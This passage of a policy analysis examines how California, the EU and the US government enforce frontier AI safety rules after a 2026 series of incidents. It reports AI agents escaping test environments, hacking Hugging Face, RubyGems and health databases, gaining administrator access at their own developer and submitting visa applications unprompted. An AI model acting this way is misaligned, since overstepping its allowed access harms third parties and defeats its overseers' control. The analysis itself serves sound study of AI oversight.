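OpenAI told the public anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. This is weak evidence that the law is unnecessary, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. Another incident came to light more slowly. Mission Local reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, or those at Anthropic and Meta.

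State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. Newsom's spokesperson replied that California had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. That is partly true. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Its required review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of an incident, which is where the law had a gap.

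### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI proposed its own changes to SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

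This would have addressed the main gap that the attack exposed. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to ask for it. It had already faced the embarrassment of disclosing the attack and was rewriting its safety rules, so a new duty might be less of a burden to it than to a rival that had done neither. A developer can sincerely want a rule and also benefit from it, especially if it worries that competitors will take less care than it does.

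The proposal is narrower than the headline. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. A developer might not have to count an attack that took over a website without exposing private data. An attack by agents on only the developer's own computers would not count either, because no third party would be involved. The changes Constantin lists would keep the $1 million cap.

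### Why California sued under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

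The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances as the basis for the case. Both laws are much older than the AI industry. The page does not cite SB 53.

**The Unfair Competition Law** forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when it knew that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models while it trained and experimented on them and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. To win under this law, the state can argue that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead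 people, without having to show that anyone came close to dying. The maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation is lower than SB 53's, but courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation.

**A public nuisance** is something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a large number of people. The classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river, but California officials have also made public nuisance claims against companies that sold dangerous products. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld much of a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was harmful. Bonta similarly argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, and that this threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

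The nuisance claim may be harder to win because OpenAI's agents attacked particular organisations, whereas lead paint was on the walls of thousands of homes. OpenAI could argue that most of the public was not harmed and that it has since fixed the weaknesses. The state's best reply would be evidence that the attacks kept happening.

Some of Bonta's allegations look like violations of SB 53. He says that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 prohibits misleading statements and violations of a developer's published framework. The case probably rests on other laws for several reasons. SB 53's rules concern catastrophic risk, so the state would have to connect each broken promise to a possible catastrophe. An internal policy on monitoring may also not be part of the published framework. Even if the state proved every violation,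 the only penalty under SB 53 would be a fine.

SB 53 preserves the remedies available under other laws, and a claim of "unlawful" practices under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of a different statute. A case that seeks much more than SB 53's penalty could therefore still lead a court to consider whether OpenAI broke SB 53.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The order to change practices would affect the pace of development most directly. If a judge barred OpenAI from further experiments with advanced cyber capabilities until it had secured its test environments, some research would have to wait, and the delay could hurt the company far more than a fine. A judge might instead order only better monitoring and regular reports, which OpenAI could probably provide without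 slowing down much.

### Eighty losses of control and a disputed subpoena

None of the state's claims had reached a verdict by early December, three weeks after Bonta filed them. In the most striking one, the state alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what each side counts as a loss of control. It could include both an agent that opened a forbidden website for a few seconds and one that broke into a company.

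The complaint does describe some serious cases. It alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code and a foreign government's database of sensitive health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support his point about other labs, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled its customers, which depends on what OpenAI said and knew.

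The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

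If the state's account is right, California's attorney general opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena, and seven weeks later still did not have a full list of the incidents. An outside group would have had far less power to get one. The lawsuit may itself be a way to get the documents, because the state can now demand evidence under the supervision of a judge, who can punish a company for withholding it.

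Using the documents will take expertise. After the 2025 legislative session, Hirst and Hossain wrote in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". This small group would have to understand experiments that OpenAI failed to control despite having a far larger technical staff.

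## What can the European Union compel, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission has the inspection powers that SB 53 does not give California's attorney general. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, order changes to it, take it off the EU market and fine the provider. By early December the Commission was known to have used only its power to demand information, although it was reportedly preparing its first formal proceedings.

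### What providers must do

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these duties and the dangers that the most advanced models may pose, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

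Article 55 of the Act sets extra duties for those models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Meta declined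 to sign in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and so promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes its own framework and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as a developer does under California's SB 53. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that this discretion and the industry's part in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. But the duty to reduce systemic risk is in the Act itself. If a company kept to a framework that promised very little, the Commission could still argue that the company had broken the law, which California's attorney general could not do under SB 53.

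### A year of duties without enforcement

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so there was no panel to raise alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

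In late November 2025, the AI Office opened a secure whistleblower tool for people inside the companies to report problems (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). But the law did not protect the tool's users from retaliation until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

By August 2026 many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some may not have broken the law, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Still, a summary takes little work to produce and its absence is easy to notice, so the duty to publish one should have been among the easiest to get companies to follow without penalties.

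A more serious lapse involved an incident in May 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report required by the Act. The Commission may find it hard to fine OpenAI for this, because its power to impose fines began only in August.

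### Four powers and one half-tested model

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer with $50 billion in revenue, also sells its model in Europe. An engineer uses the whistleblower tool to tell the AI Office that the company never finished testing whether the model could help users with biological weapons.

**Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that Larkfield has to keep and any other information needed to judge whether the company is complying. It must explain the purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. It would ask which tests Larkfield had planned, which it had run, and what the results were. Larkfield would have to admit that tests were missing, refuse to answer, or lie to an office that had already heard from the engineer. Refusing or lying could bring a fine even if the model turned out to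 be safe.

**Evaluations (Article 92).** Suppose Larkfield replies that its testing was adequate but gives few details. The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can demand access through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model) or by deeper technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts. The AI Office could therefore run the tests that Larkfield skipped, whereas no authority in California can insist on them under SB 53.

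**Corrective measures (Article 93).** If the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission could require Larkfield to reduce that risk. The Commission can also require a company to restrict the availability of its model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If Larkfield offered to finish the tests and add safeguards, the Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

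An order to withdraw the model would apply only in the EU. If a fifth of Larkfield's sales were there, four weeks off the market might cost it around $40 million, compared with $200 million for a worldwide delay. Larkfield might still prefer to fix the model everywhere, because its customers elsewhere would want to know why the EU had ordered its withdrawal.

**Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield that would be $1.5 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in revenue. The maximum of 7% or €35 million given in some accounts applies to AI practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

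Larkfield would also have rights of defence. The Commission adopted detailed rules for these cases in July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover a company's access to the Commission's file and its written reply to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary decisions but take time. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

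### Who can report a problem

The AI Office now has three channels for reports from outside.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders | General-purpose models and the AI systems that the office supervises | Yes |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches of the duties for general-purpose models | No |
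| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the office supervises | No |

Larkfield's contractors could use the whistleblower tool, although SB 53's new protections exclude them. Members of the public have a narrower route, because their complaints must concern an AI *system*, such as a chatbot, and the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to guidance from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that complainants must identify themselves so that officials can check whether they are entitled to complain. Someone worried about a model that Larkfield had never built into a product would struggle to use the complaint tool, but could still write to the AI Office informally.

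### From the first letters to possible proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was not so simple. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

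Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers protected their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules.

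The Commission did not name the companies at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). By then the Commission was looking into the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had broken into three other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews.

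In November the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarised these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, based on an article in Rapporteur.

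On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson who was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

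The Commission's public warnings had been much sterner. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) observed that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. By early December there was no sign that the Commission had ordered a recall or used its power to evaluate a model.

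### The case for starting with dialogue

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received a safety request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. Under this approach, officials save their formal powers for companies that have left questions unanswered. The Act supports this approach by allowing structured dialogue before the Commission demands access to a model or requires corrective measures.

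There are good reasons to begin with cooperation. The science of testing frontier models is young, and the companies know more about their models than the regulator does. If officials start with threats, companies may have lawyers write replies that reveal as little as possible. Cooperation has sometimes produced access that no law required. In spring 2026, before the Commission could demand access to any model, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports. The approach also resembles the lower levels of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator tries persuasion before punishment.

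However, voluntary cooperation did not get the AI Office enough information about the summer's incidents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The remark appears in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The complaint may be slightly unfair, because Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Benifei could still be right if the notice arrived after the blog post, but either way the EU depended on OpenAI for the news.

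The AI Office's small staff is a reason for the Commission to favour dialogue, but it also raises doubt about whether the Commission can do much else. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Other counts are similar. The headline of an Associated Press story by McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, gave the new team 38 people, and Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Estimates that CSIS cited in May put about 18 models above the EU's main threshold, or about one for every two members of the unit. The office can also call on the scientific panel and outside experts, but a few difficult investigations at once could still occupy most of the unit.

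Because the office is short of staff, it has to trust much of what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain, with other signatories, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check declarations about matters such as computing power and test results, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement, but their point about verification is hard to dispute. A request for information is much more likely to reveal that Larkfield skipped a test than that it ran the test badly.

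If the Commission opens proceedings in December or January, it will have gone from its first formal requests to a formal case in about five months. That is fast for a regulator, but slow compared with the pace at which developers release new models.

### Models that never leave the company

Both sets of attacks began in companies' internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests. The answer matters for the pace of development, because a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

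The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing something on the market. He thinks experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit it well.

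The Commission takes a broader view, telling Tech Policy Press that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act gives this some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission's statement that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident fits this reading, since that incident also happened during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

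The Commission's case is probably strongest when the company later releases the model. If Larkfield trained a model in January and began selling it in Europe in June, officials could reasonably ask how it had controlled the model in between. Their case would be weaker if Larkfield never released the model. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act says that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. But if Larkfield used the model to write most of the code for its products, the Commission could argue that the model was essential to providing them.

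Even if the Act applies, some of its powers would achieve little. Withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if it was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and switched to another. He wanted regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company had fixed its safety problems. Such a requirement could slow a developer's research directly, which a recall would not.

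The uncertainty could also give companies a reason to use dangerous models only internally. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, Inside IT reported. Following this advice would protect the public from misuse by customers, but a company that kept running the model internally would be harder for the Commission to regulate. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic might lead to the first court ruling on how far the exemption extends, because either company would have good reason to rely on it.

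## Do commitments without penalties hold?

California and the European Union can fine a developer that breaks their rules. The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies are not legally required to keep. If developers keep these promises about as reliably as they obey laws, penalties matter less than advocates of stronger enforcement think.

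### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, guarding unreleased model weights against theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do. The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

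Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China and most of the leading American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, this last promise goes further than SB 53, which requires no such limit. But most of the twelve frameworks that researchers graded in December 2025 named no capability level at which the company would pause, and campaigners have accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

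### What sixteen companies could show

Wang and colleagues tested the White House commitments by breaking them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for an indicator if evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

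The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which had signed last, came bottom with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores also varied a lot between commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. The average score for protecting model weights was only about 20% (the paper gives both 17% and 23%, apparently because it scores Palantir inconsistently). Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no such models and got most of their points automatically.

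A company may have kept its word despite a low score, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security has some reason not to describe it. High scores are also weak evidence, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, got its point on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

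The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to meeting the commitments. If so, part of the score measures what companies would have done anyway.

Still, 53% is high compared with the result of New York City's hiring law, which carried fines. Researchers found audits for only 5% of employers. The comparison favors the commitments, because the companies that made them had volunteered, while many of the employers may not have been covered by the law. But it suggests that a weakly enforced law can achieve less than a promise by companies that want to be seen keeping it.

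### Up to 30 days of government review

The Trump administration began 2026 with a largely hands-off policy and moved towards early government access to new models. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May that CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release. Later that month the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on the subject. President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

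The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public gets the model.

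The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that declines the invitation breaks no rule. Even so, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a major change of approach.

Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026) asked in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a developer is following a framework they have not seen.

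### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. An executive order that Trump signed the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies' promises are in the accord, not the executive order.

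The accord followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks companies to set up four layers of control but gives no dates for them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the layers in detail. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

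| What the accord promises | What the companies agreed to do, and by when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
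| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from these teams and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety. The accord sets no deadline for an auditor to finish its work.

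The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, dismisses its auditor or leaves the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also is not meant to slow anyone down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Development would slow only if an auditor found something alarming and the board decided to stop.

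### What officials can do to a company that refuses

Some commentators say developers already need federal approval in practice, and Conner called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate. No statute requires developers to ask for permission, but they might think it wise to ask after what happened to Anthropic in June.

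Anthropic released its Fable model publicly on 9 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on anonymous officials, describes what followed. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. Senior officials, including the treasury secretary, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, the administration imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and Anthropic had to pull Fable.

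This was probably the closest US officials had come to ordering a halt to a frontier model, and they acted within days, without a frontier AI law. The June order did not prevent this. It says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. The withdrawal was in effect temporary, since Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, by November.

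Officials have also made informal requests. They asked OpenAI to limit access to its GPT-5.6 model, according to CNBC. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reported that in September they asked both companies to hold back models from British testers until US systems were secure. In October the task force told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their models immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had prompted this by submitting visa applications during testing. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but no federal statute lets it fine a company that fails to do so.

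Government contracts could also give officials leverage, because agencies can buy AI from another developer. But a developer loses only one customer when a contract is cancelled, while an export control can cut it off from most of its market within a weekend. Export controls are also the clearest evidence that officials have used their power over frontier models, and companies probably take the informal requests seriously partly because they remember June.

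That makes the accord a poor test of whether promises hold without penalties. If all six companies hire auditors by 31 December, they may have done so to keep their word, to reassure the public, or to avoid action by officials.

This kind of pressure has drawbacks that a law might avoid. A developer can plan around a statute, but it cannot easily predict what an official will ask for next week. By late June some people in the industry missed the more regular oversight of the Biden years, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Officials can also use informal power for purposes other than safety. Keeping models from British testers might protect American computer systems for a few weeks, but it also means fewer independent experts examine the models. The MONITOR Act would replace such improvisation with an approval process set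 out in law.

### The case for accords

An accord can be much faster than a statute. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have external auditors three months after signing. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028.

The accord can also cover events that legislators did not foresee. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The accord explicitly includes the principle that companies should ensure their models do not hack other systems, and it applies during training as well as after release. Lawyers still disagree about how far the EU's AI Act applies to a company's internal tests, but a company that signs the accord has at least accepted in principle that outsiders should assess what happens in them.

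Wang and colleagues, who criticize how the 2023 commitments worked, mention other advantages. Companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, choose the safest one instead of the one with the least legal risk, and use the same approach in several countries. This flexibility is more useful where nobody yet knows the best method, as with monitoring thousands of AI agents at once.

Companies may also share more with officials they don't regard as opponents. On the day of the accord, the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). CAISI's agreements gave it access to unreleased models that no US law entitled it to see. California's attorney general, by contrast, issued a subpoena and then complained that OpenAI had answered it with blog posts.

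Public promises can matter to companies that need public trust. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it signed the accord, and it had to convince investors that it could manage its risks. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke about the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### The case against them

If there is no fine for breaking a promise, whether a company keeps it depends heavily on whether customers would notice. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, has signed the accord. Hiring an auditor might cost it a few million dollars, and everyone would notice if it didn't hire one, so it probably will. But if the auditor advises a four-week delay for more tests, following that advice would cost $200 million. The auditor's report goes to a committee of Larkfield's own board. If the committee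 keeps the report private, customers won't know that Larkfield ignored the advice.

The companies also decide much of what they have to do. The January deadline is for "minimum internal standards", which two companies could meet in very different ways. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which may hope to be hired again. Illinois's law also lets companies choose their auditors, but the state can take a company to court if it doesn't hire one.

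Internal teams do not help if executives overrule them. Basu noted that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem but no one who could make the executives act. The accord gives that job to a committee of the company's board.

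A company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time, and developers that never signed aren't bound by it. Companies would feel the most pressure to withdraw when a competitor was ahead, which may also be when they are most tempted to skip safety work. A new president might also lose interest in a predecessor's accord. The commitments companies made under President Biden formally outlasted his executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, but nobody in government had ever been responsible for monitoring them.

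Not all of the accord's supporters thought it was enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". Months earlier, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, had said that the White House's interest in testing models was a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The summer's incidents gave that view more support.

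### How a promise gains legal force

A voluntary promise can become enforceable without any new AI law if a company misleads people about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on one of those state laws.

Whether a company is liable for deception depends largely on what it said. If Larkfield tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its safety controls when none has, it has made a false statement of fact. If it says it plans to hire an auditor and later changes its mind, a regulator may have to show that Larkfield never meant to hire one. If it says only that it takes safety seriously, nobody could prove the statement false. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, much as SB 53 does, and it lets a company openly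 withdraw a promise before breaking it.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken privacy promises to its users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is the official best placed to bring such a case, and as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force he already deals with the companies that signed the accord. But he might hesitate to accuse one of them of breaking an agreement that the president has compared to a constitution.

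A company that sells shares to the public can also face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors about something important. Investors could sue, for example, if a developer lied about having working controls on its agents and its share price fell when the truth came out. Such lawsuits protect investors' money rather than the public's safety, but a large enough claim could still make executives more careful.

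The government could also write the accord's promises into its contracts. A supplier that broke them could lose the contract, and one that knowingly lied about compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. This would affect only companies that wanted federal business.

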